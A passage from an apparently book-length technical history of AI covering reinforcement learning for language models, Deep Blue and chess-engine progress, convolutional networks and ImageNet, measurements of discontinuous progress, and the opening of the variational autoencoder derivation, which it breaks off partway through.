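In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. By then the most prominent use of reinforcement learning was training language models.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, for example 1 if a mathematical answer is correct. As in checkers, it is hard to tell which choices led to the result, but here there are thousands of tokens instead of dozens of moves.

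Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017 and later used to train ChatGPT, trains a second network, the value function, to estimate after each token how much reward the answer will eventually earn. To judge whether a token made the answer better or worse than expected, PPO adds up the temporal-difference errors from that token onwards, giving later errors less weight, as in TD(λ). It then makes the better tokens more likely and the worse ones less likely, and removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update.

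The second network is often as large as the language model itself, which makes training expensive, and it is hard to judge a half-finished answer. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

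If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every token in the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the wrong answers gets about −0.58. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and many other developers adopted GRPO too.

GRPO returns to learning from the final outcome, which Sutton had argued against in 1988. It gives every step in an answer the same credit, however useful the step was, and it learns nothing from a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. But a language model can easily attempt a question many times, and averaging over the attempts removes some of the luck that made outcomes an unreliable training signal in Sutton's random walks.

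Value functions are still competitive, however. In April 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported that VAPO, a modified PPO, scored 60% on a set of competition mathematics problems. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, had scored 50% starting from the same model. VAPO changed several things at once, so the ten-point gain is not all due to its value function, but it is evidence that judging an answer before it is finished can still be worth the extra computation.

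## Deep Blue and the chess record, 1970s to today

While TD-Gammon was learning to judge backgammon positions, chess programmers were still writing down by hand what made a chess position good. Their programs improved mainly by searching more. Early programs were designed to pick out a few moves to consider, as people do, but in the late 1970s Chess 4.5 did better by relying on speed. Among the special-purpose machines that followed, Belle, from Bell Laboratories, reached master level in the early 1980s, and Deep Thought reached grandmaster level in 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Thought's chip, then joined IBM and built Deep Blue with Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane.

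### How Deep Blue worked

The 1997 Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 chips that could only play chess. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine averaged about 200 million. It examined close to 40 billion positions for each move. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

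The chips were fast because each had a grid of 64 circuits, one for every square of the board, working in parallel. To find a capture, the circuits holding the moving side's pieces signaled every square those pieces attacked. The chip selected the most valuable enemy piece under attack, and then the least valuable piece that could take it. Taking a queen with a pawn is usually a good move, so this put promising moves first, as alpha-beta pruning requires.

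A typical search looked 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and had three stages:

1. One processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions.
2. All 30 processors shared out those positions and searched four plies further, which multiplied the number by about a thousand again.
3. The chips searched the last four plies and scored the final positions.

The processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the search depth. This let the programmers put complicated rules in the software without slowing the machine down. The most important rules were selective extensions, which made the machine search further wherever a move left the opponent little choice. In 1997 it followed some of these forcing lines for about 40 plies.

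At the end of each line, the chips kept following captures and some checks until the position settled, as Shannon had recommended. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this made a program as strong as one that searched four plies deeper without it. The extra captures usually multiply the number of positions by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

The scoring formula was much more detailed than Shannon's. A quick calculation covered the pieces and where they stood. If the result was close enough to affect the choice of move, a slower one added features such as pawn structure and trapped pieces. Before castling, for example, it scored how safe the king would be on each side of the board and in the centre, and combined the three scores according to how easy castling would be. The team set the weights largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

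Deep Blue also used stored data. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games supplied further suggestions. For endgames, the machine could look up the correct result of any position with five or fewer pieces.

### The matches with Kasparov

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. The score was level after four games, but he had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed was not enough. For the rematch, the team gave chess knowledge priority over speed. They also made the weights easy to change and adjusted them between games.

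An accidental test suggests that the chess knowledge mattered. A hardware bug slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about the same as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs.

Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch against Kasparov 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. Deep Blue's results corresponded to a rating of about 2875, compared with about 2815 for Kasparov, but Hsu warned against taking the machine's figure too seriously because it rested on six games. IBM then retired the machine. The match showed that a computer could beat the champion under normal tournament conditions, but it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

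### Six decades of ratings

Chess has the longest measured record in AI, because Elo ratings put programs from different decades on one scale. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and reports an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports a gain of around 50 points a year over the previous four decades. Their samples differ, but both show a long and fairly steady rise.

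The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs against each other on standard hardware. The top-rated program in 1984 had a rating of 1631. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the association's ratings up to 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, which would have been roughly 500 points. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and happened when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program, Rybka 3, at the same time.

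Deep Blue is not on the Swedish list. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top program on the list first passed the top human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov's rating was 2851. Programs earn these ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison with people is approximate, but it suggests that IBM's special hardware put Deep Blue about nine years ahead of ordinary computers. The date of the first victory over a champion also depended on how much someone was willing to spend, so it could not be predicted from the steady improvement of chess programs on PCs alone.

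### Forecasts from the curve and from intuition

Even so, the curve was a better guide than intuition. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer champion by 1967 was thirty years too early. Other experts underestimated the pace of progress. Thompson and colleagues quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took 19 years.

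By the 1990s, people could extrapolate from several decades of chess programs' ratings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in 1990, predicting that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 rating points a year since 1960. AI Impacts reproduces a graph, apparently from around 1993, whose projection was roughly correct.

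A program that started at the Swedish list's 1631 points in 1984 and gained 40 points a year would reach Kasparov's 2851 in 2014. At 50 points a year, it would get there in 2008. Programs actually reached that rating in 2006. Both errors are much smaller than Simon and Newell's, although the 50-point rate comes partly from later data that a forecaster in 1984 did not have.

Hsu based his forecast on his knowledge of the hardware. In 1999 he was starting a company to make a new chess chip, and he wrote that a desktop machine with this chip might beat the world champion as early as 2000. Better software eventually made this possible without a special chip, and in 2006 the PC program Deep Fritz beat the champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

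### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

Chess programs and their hardware improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Thompson and colleagues compared each program's rating with the computing power it used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, close to the 200 the Deep Blue team had assumed in its planning. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

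The 88% is probably too high as an estimate of hardware's share. Newer programs had both faster computers and better software, so a calculation that includes only computing power counts simultaneous software improvements as hardware gains. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments in which extra computing power improved performance, but the 88% does not come from those experiments.

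Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress, though she calls the evidence very noisy. Some of that evidence comes from Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who in the 1970s played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra ply required about six times as much speed and added around 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less after that. David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn argued that the gains from 1978 to 1989 also came to 200 points per ply. Grace objects that this would mean eleven years of better software contributed almost nothing. On the same hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

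A more direct method is to run a modern program on less computing power. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a leading free program from 2016. He improved the measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The program played against copies of itself whose time was repeatedly halved. The table shows every third halving.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Loss from the row above |
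|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 813 |

Hippke first concluded that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994. The 2021 version of the analysis used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old processors, and moved the date to 1997. In practice, PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress. Matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish 8 may have been stronger on slow machines than the table indicates.

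Phones provide a less controlled example. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 played at grandmaster level on a phone with a 528 MHz processor, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. The program searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

### Why the shares depend on the question

Hippke's second test responded to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered prizes for such experiments. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To tell them apart, he proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would measure how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one on the old one's hardware. The second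 would measure how much compute the old program needs to match the new one on modern hardware.

Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won it using about one-fiftieth of the compute. Twenty years of cheaper hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware was much more important for making 1995-level play cheaper. But software was more important for reaching the strength of 2015, because the old programs gained so little from extra compute that no practical amount would have been enough.

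The table of Stockfish 8's ratings shows why. At the highest ratings, a software improvement that adds 62 points has the same effect as using eight times the compute. Between 34,000 and 273,000 positions per move, each doubling of compute adds over 100 points, so using only about 1.5 times the compute adds the same 62 points. A statement such as "software contributed half" therefore means little unless the level of play is specified.

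Hippke also compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 and attributed 30–50% of the gain to compute and the rest to software. He found that software's share grows with the number of years between the two programs, because compute brings diminishing returns.

One reader of Christiano's post objected more generally that chess has a long, smooth record partly because it improved slowly, through many small tricks. A problem solved by one breakthrough has no such record. Researchers who study chess because its record is good may therefore underestimate how often progress comes in jumps. Go is a partial example, since its programs improved greatly after 2006 with a new search method and again with AlphaGo.

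### Learned evaluation, from 2020

For most of this period, people wrote the formulas that chess programs used to score positions. AlphaZero showed that a program could learn to score them, but its large network needed specialised processors. The network that Stockfish adopted in August 2020 was small enough to run on an ordinary PC. Yu Nasu had introduced its design, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), for shogi in 2018.

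The program avoids repeating work. Each input to the 2020 network represents a piece on a particular square and the position of a king. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, almost all the inputs stay the same, so the program takes the stored first-layer sums, subtracts the weights for a knight on g1, and adds those for a knight on f3. Only the later layers, which are much smaller, need a full calculation.

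According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions scored by moderate-depth searches. The network learned to estimate, without searching, the score a search would give, much as Samuel's checkers program had. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and used the network to score the positions at the end of each line it searched.

The network roughly halved the search speed but still made the program at least 80 points stronger, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the design. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that the first full release with the network was about 130 points stronger, though that release also included other changes. According to *SF wiki exploration*, which cites the project's documentation, the handwritten formula was about 250 points weaker by August 2023, and the developers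 deleted it.

Chess engines have kept improving. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 (2024) analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 (2021), at about the same quality. Version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Hardware has also improved, and on the most powerful machines Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, over twice Deep Blue's rate.

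Learned evaluation makes it even harder to separate software from hardware. The network counts as software when it runs on a PC, but training its weights takes a large amount of computing. Christiano wanted to exclude or at least measure such contributions, because they can make human programmers' work look more productive than it was. A comparison that counts only the compute used during a game leaves out the compute used for training.

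## Convolutional networks, 1980 to today

Chess programmers replaced handwritten scoring formulas with learned ones in the early 2020s. Computer vision researchers had made the same change about ten years earlier, when they replaced hand-designed visual features with convolutional networks. By then the networks' basic design was more than thirty years old. Their victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest is probably the best-known example of a sudden jump in AI, although measurements make the jump look smaller than its reputation suggests.

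### How convolution works

In an ordinary network layer, every unit receives every input through its own weight, which works poorly for pictures. A unit that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can't detect an edge in another, which is why Rosenblatt's perceptron had to learn circles and triangles separately for each half of its field of view. The layer also has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

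A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. A 2×2 filter with −1 in both left cells and +1 in both right cells gives a high number where a dark area has a brighter one on its right. In the table, 0 is a dark pixel and 1 a bright one, and the picture shows a bright rectangle in the upper right corner.

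| Row | Pixels | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 | |

The first 2 comes from placing the filter over the second and third pixels of rows 1 and 2, which gives −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The output is high along the rectangle's left edge, lower where the edge ends, and 0 everywhere else. If the rectangle moves, the high numbers move with it, because the filter has the same weights at every position, a property called weight sharing.

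Pooling then shrinks the output. Max pooling, a common kind, keeps only the largest number in each block. Two-by-two blocks reduce the sixteen numbers to four, with 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. These four numbers stay the same if the rectangle moves one pixel to the left, but they change if it moves one pixel to the right, because the edge crosses into the next block. Pooling therefore makes a network tolerant of some small shifts but not all.

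In practice, a convolutional layer has many filters, each with its own grid of outputs. Filters in the next layer take input from all these grids, so they can combine edges into corners, and later layers can combine corners into larger shapes. Backpropagation adjusts the filters' weights like any others in the network, so nobody has to design the filters by hand.

The first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 winner, shows how much this saves. Its input is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, which gives 290,400 outputs. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights.

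| Design of the layer | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Every input joined to every output | about 44 billion |
| Each output joined to its own patch, with separate weights | about 105 million |
| Each output joined to its own patch, with shared weights | 34,848 |

Sharing the weights leaves far fewer numbers to learn from the same examples. The layer still does about 105 million multiplications for each picture, as many as it would without sharing.

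### From the Neocognitron to bank cheques

Fukushima, who worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based the Neocognitron on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual system. In that model, some cells respond to a line in one place, and others respond to the same line anywhere in a wider area. The Neocognitron alternates layers of these two kinds of cell. Its "S-cells" are filters with shared weights, and its "C-cells" pool their outputs, responding strongly if any of the S-cells below them does.

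Fukushima trained the network without giving it the right answers. Each time he showed it a pattern, the program strengthened the connections of the S-cells that responded most strongly, and copied the change to every cell that shared their weights. After 20 showings of each digit from 0 to 4, a different C-cell in the last layer responded to each digit, even if the digit was shifted, distorted or noisy. The network could also separate all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen settings and training patterns. Fukushima expected more filters to help, but his computer did not have enough memory to try them.

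The digit reader of 1989 kept the shared filters but learned them by backpropagation, so they came to detect whatever reduced the error on labelled digits. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a larger version, LeNet-5. It has seven layers and 345,308 connections, but only about 60,000 parameters because of weight sharing.

LeNet-5 was part of a system for reading the amounts on bank cheques. Digits on a cheque often touch or break into pieces, so separating them can be harder than recognising them. The system cut the writing in many possible ways and used LeNet-5 to score each piece as every possible character. It then searched for the sequence with the lowest total penalty that formed a valid amount. Banks considered such a system worthwhile if it read half of all cheques with less than 1% of them wrong and left the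 rest to people. On 646 printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%.

American banks began using LeCun's convolutional network to read cheques in June 1996, and LeCun and colleagues reported that it was reading millions a day. At one point, LeCun's technology read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Convolutional networks were therefore commercially useful 16 years after the Neocognitron, halfway through the 32 years between it and AlexNet.

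### Out of favour

Neural networks read cheques well but did poorly on larger, more complicated pictures such as photographs. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that reduced a picture to features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch, and a support vector machine learned to classify pictures from those features. Around 2012 a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

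A large network also needed far more labelled pictures than anyone had. Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in 2007, set out to collect them because she had noticed that vision programs of every kind, not just neural networks, did better with larger and more varied data. Her earlier dataset had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. For the new one, she took roughly 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and planned to find hundreds of pictures for each.

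Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. They finished in two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team searched the web for a word such as "whippet", in several languages, and asked workers whether each result showed one. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the number of votes a picture needed depended on its category, because people agree more easily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. In a check of sampled categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct. By 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures.

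Few people expected ImageNet to matter. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told Li she had "taken this idea way too far", and that researchers doubted existing algorithms could benefit from so much data. When ImageNet appeared in 2009, the conference included it only in a poster session. Li's group turned part of it into an annual contest to attract interest, but the first two contests seemed to prove the doubters right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, and fewer teams entered the second contest than the first.

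### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered the ImageNet competition with a network of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. The convolutional layers contained about 4% of the parameters but did over 90% of the arithmetic, and removing any one of them made the results worse.

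AlexNet's overall design was much like that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s. The differences were mainly its size and several methods that made such a large network trainable. One was the rectified unit, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive sum, so the gradient does not shrink at each layer as it does with the logistic function. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that rectified units reached the same training error about six times as fast as units with an S-shaped function. Fukushima's S-cells had already used the rectified function in 1980.

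A network with 60 million parameters can easily overfit 1.2 million pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced overfitting with dropout, which Hinton's group had just developed. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in two of the final layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others. After training, it uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. The program also made extra training examples by cropping the pictures at random and reflecting them.

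The network ran on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, which cost about $500 each. Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, as convolution requires. In 2006 Nvidia had announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use the cards for work other than graphics. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split the network between them. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the pictures. It used roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, nearly three million times as much as the digit reader of 1989. The workstation that trained the digit reader would have needed more than 20,000 years for the same training. The result came three years after cheap programmable graphics cards and ImageNet were both available.

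Published accounts give two error rates for AlexNet because the team submitted more than one entry. A single network had an error rate of about 18%. Averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images reduced this to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, first trained on a larger release of ImageNet, reduced it to 15.3%, the winning figure. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used only the contest's images and had an error rate of 26.2%, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

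### Residual networks

By 2014 nearly every team used convolutional networks, and Google's winning entry, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%. More training data explains only part of the progress in these years. In a related contest, to find every object in a picture, the best score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, while the organisers also enlarged the training set. Russakovsky and colleagues report that, when trained on the larger set, the 2013 winner's method scored 26.3% and the same team's 2014 method scored 32.0%. Better methods therefore contributed more than the extra pictures, although those methods included larger networks that needed more computing. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of its training compute.

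The best networks of 2014 had about 20 layers, and simply adding more did not help. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by passing its signals unchanged through the extra layers, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

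Their residual network, or ResNet, makes the solution easy to find. Each block of layers calculates a change to its input, and a shortcut adds the input back:

output = input + change

A block that can't improve on its input only has to learn a change of zero. The shortcut around each block also helps keep the gradient from shrinking toward zero, because the slope of each block is 1 plus the slope of its change. If two blocks have changes with slopes of 0.1 and 0.2, the slope through both is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. Without the shortcuts, it would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

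ResNets of up to 152 layers won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2017 winner reached 2.25%, and the organisers then ended the classification contest. AlphaGo Zero's network was also a ResNet.

### Convolution beside vision transformers

In 2020 Google researchers showed that an image network could work largely without sliding filters. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and processes each patch using information from all the others. The design contains almost no assumption that nearby pixels belong together, so the network has to learn this from data. Vision transformers were slightly less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million contest pictures, but more accurate when trained on 300 million pictures.

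Convolutional networks have stayed close to transformers in accuracy. In 2022 researchers at Meta and Berkeley modernised the ResNet with ideas from transformers and matched the transformers' accuracy on ImageNet. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind found the two kinds of network about equally accurate when they had similar data and compute. Transformers have become the usual choice for large models that handle both pictures and text, partly because one design can handle both. Convolution remains common on phones and cameras, which need fast, small networks, and in medical imaging, where labelled pictures are scarce. Most vision transformers also begin with a convolution, because their first step applies the same weights to every patch of the image.

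### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts measures how sudden such an advance is by calculating how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. It then subtracts the years that actually passed to get the size of the discontinuity. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the rise would represent 100 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 95 years.

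For ImageNet, the earlier rate of progress comes from the winners of 2010 and 2011. How AlexNet compares with that rate depends on the scale, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore uses three scales, and the table applies each to the 16.4% figure. The second scale counts how many times the error rate halved, and the third uses 1 divided by the error rate in percent.

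| Scale | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Halvings | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 6 years |

None of these reaches ten years, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts as substantial. The 15.3% figure would not change that.

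However, the baseline is very weak because it consists of two winning scores, from 2010 and 2011, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had improved by 1 point instead of 2.4, AlexNet's jump would have equalled about 10, 13 or 18 years of progress on the three scales. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between those two contests, which alone might have moved the winning score by a point or so. The new categories make the earlier rate uncertain, but they cannot explain AlexNet's lead, because it got 17.0% wrong on the 2010 pictures.

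The years after 2012 give a better idea of what happened.

| Year | Winner | Error rate | Halvings since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.91 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.67 in two years |

Error rates fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, the year of AlexNet, so 2012 looks more like the start of a steeper trend than a single leap. A forecaster who expected progress to return to its old rate after AlexNet would have been badly wrong.

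AlexNet was also less isolated than it appears from the ImageNet record alone. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, and in 2011 they won a traffic-sign recognition contest with fewer errors than people made. Anyone following several contests would have had some warning of AlexNet's success.

### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts gave the ImageNet test to five people without special training, and their median error rate was 19%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 14 years to reach this level, counting from LeNet-5 in 1998 to AlexNet in 2012. Programs passed a trained person's error rate of 5.1% only three years later, when a single ResNet reached 4.49%. By comparison, chess programs took thirty years to go from beating Dreyfus to beating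 Kasparov.

The 5.1% came from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in a list of a thousand. The list includes 120 breeds of dog, so the test measures knowledge of categories as well as eyesight. At least one of the two people was right on 97.6% of the 204 pictures they both labelled, which suggests a better-trained person could have beaten 5.1% comfortably. The three years are therefore a rough estimate for one narrow task and don't show that computers could see as well as people by 2015.

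### How common large jumps are

ImageNet was one case in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in areas as different as bridges, explosives and ships. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Many of these jumps could come from sparse early records, so AI Impacts also judged which ones clearly broke with a well-established trend. Ten events did so with jumps of more than a century. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* adds five events with clear jumps of ten to a hundred years.

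These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. About 32% of its trends had a clear jump of more than a century's progress. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the technologies. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them. The AI Impacts study provides little evidence about AI in particular, because its only AI trends are chess and image recognition.

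Some entries in the study also resemble AlexNet in that progress sped up after the jump. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by about 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16. The size of the jump alone did little to indicate how much faster progress would become.

### Why a modest jump changed the field

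Researchers choosing a method compare its results with those of the alternatives, whereas AI Impacts compares them with past results. In 2012 AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points, while the second, third and fourth teams were within one point of each other. With 100,000 test pictures, luck could not explain such a gap. The older methods also seemed to have stalled. Xerox, the 2011 winner, did slightly worse in 2012, with an error rate of 27.1%, though the organisers had replaced 90 of the categories with breeds of dog.

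The result was also surprising, which made it more persuasive. Li recalls that most people in the field saw neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, LeCun stood up and called it proof.

AlexNet gave other researchers an obvious next step. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics cards). Hand-designed features could not improve this way, because each improvement needed a new idea about what to look for. The hardware cost about a thousand dollars and the team published its code, so a small laboratory could repeat the work and try to improve on it.

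Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students. The 2013 contest had 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the great majority of entries used convolutional networks.

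## Variational autoencoders and image generation, 2013 to today

AlexNet and its successors label pictures. A generative model produces new pictures that resemble its training examples. Training one is awkward because there is no correct picture to compare a new one with. The variational autoencoder (VAE) of 2013 avoided this problem by learning to copy existing pictures in a way that also lets it generate new ones.

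### Why an ordinary autoencoder can't make new pictures

An autoencoder, a design from the 1980s, consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the picture from the code. The loss is the difference between the original and the copy, so nobody has to label the pictures.

Feeding random codes to the decoder usually produces nonsense rather than new pictures. Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder gives every handwritten 3 a code between 40 and 41 and every 8 a code between −15 and −14. The decoder's copies of these digits may be excellent, but it has had no training on codes in the gaps, such as 12, and a random number will usually fall in a gap. Real codes have many dimensions, so the gaps take up nearly all of the space.

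### The variational objective

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) independently introduced the same remedy. For each picture, the encoder outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for every code dimension, and the program draws the code at random from the normal distribution they describe. Training also pulls these distributions towards the standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the decoder is trained on codes throughout that region. After training, a program can draw a code from the standard normal and decode it into a new picture.

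The exact objective comes from asking the model to give the training pictures a high probability. Let *x* be a picture and *z* a code. Then *p*(*z*) is the standard normal, *p*(*x*|*z*) is the probability of the picture according to the decoder, and *q*(*z*|*x*) is the encoder's distribution. The probability of the picture, *p*(*x*), is the average of *p*(*x*|*z*) over all possible codes. That average is impractical to calculate, because almost no codes have a real chance of producing any particular picture. The derivation avoids it in four steps:

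1. By the rules of probability, *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*|*z*) × *p*(*z*) / *p*(*z*|*x*) for any code, where *p*(*z*|*x*) is the true probability of the code given the picture.
2. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log *q*(*z*|*x*), gives log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*|*z*) − [log *q*(*z*|*x*) − log *p*(*z*)] + [log *q*(*z*|*x*) − log *p*(*z*|*x*)].
3. Averaging over codes drawn from the encoder leaves the left side unchanged, since it doesn't contain *z*. Each bracket becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is never negative.
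4. The last divergence contains *p*(*z*|*x*), which is also impractical to calculate. Dropping it can only make the right side smaller.

What remains is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*), and training raises it:

objective = average of log *p*(*x*|*z*) − distance of *q*(*z*|*x*) from the standard normal

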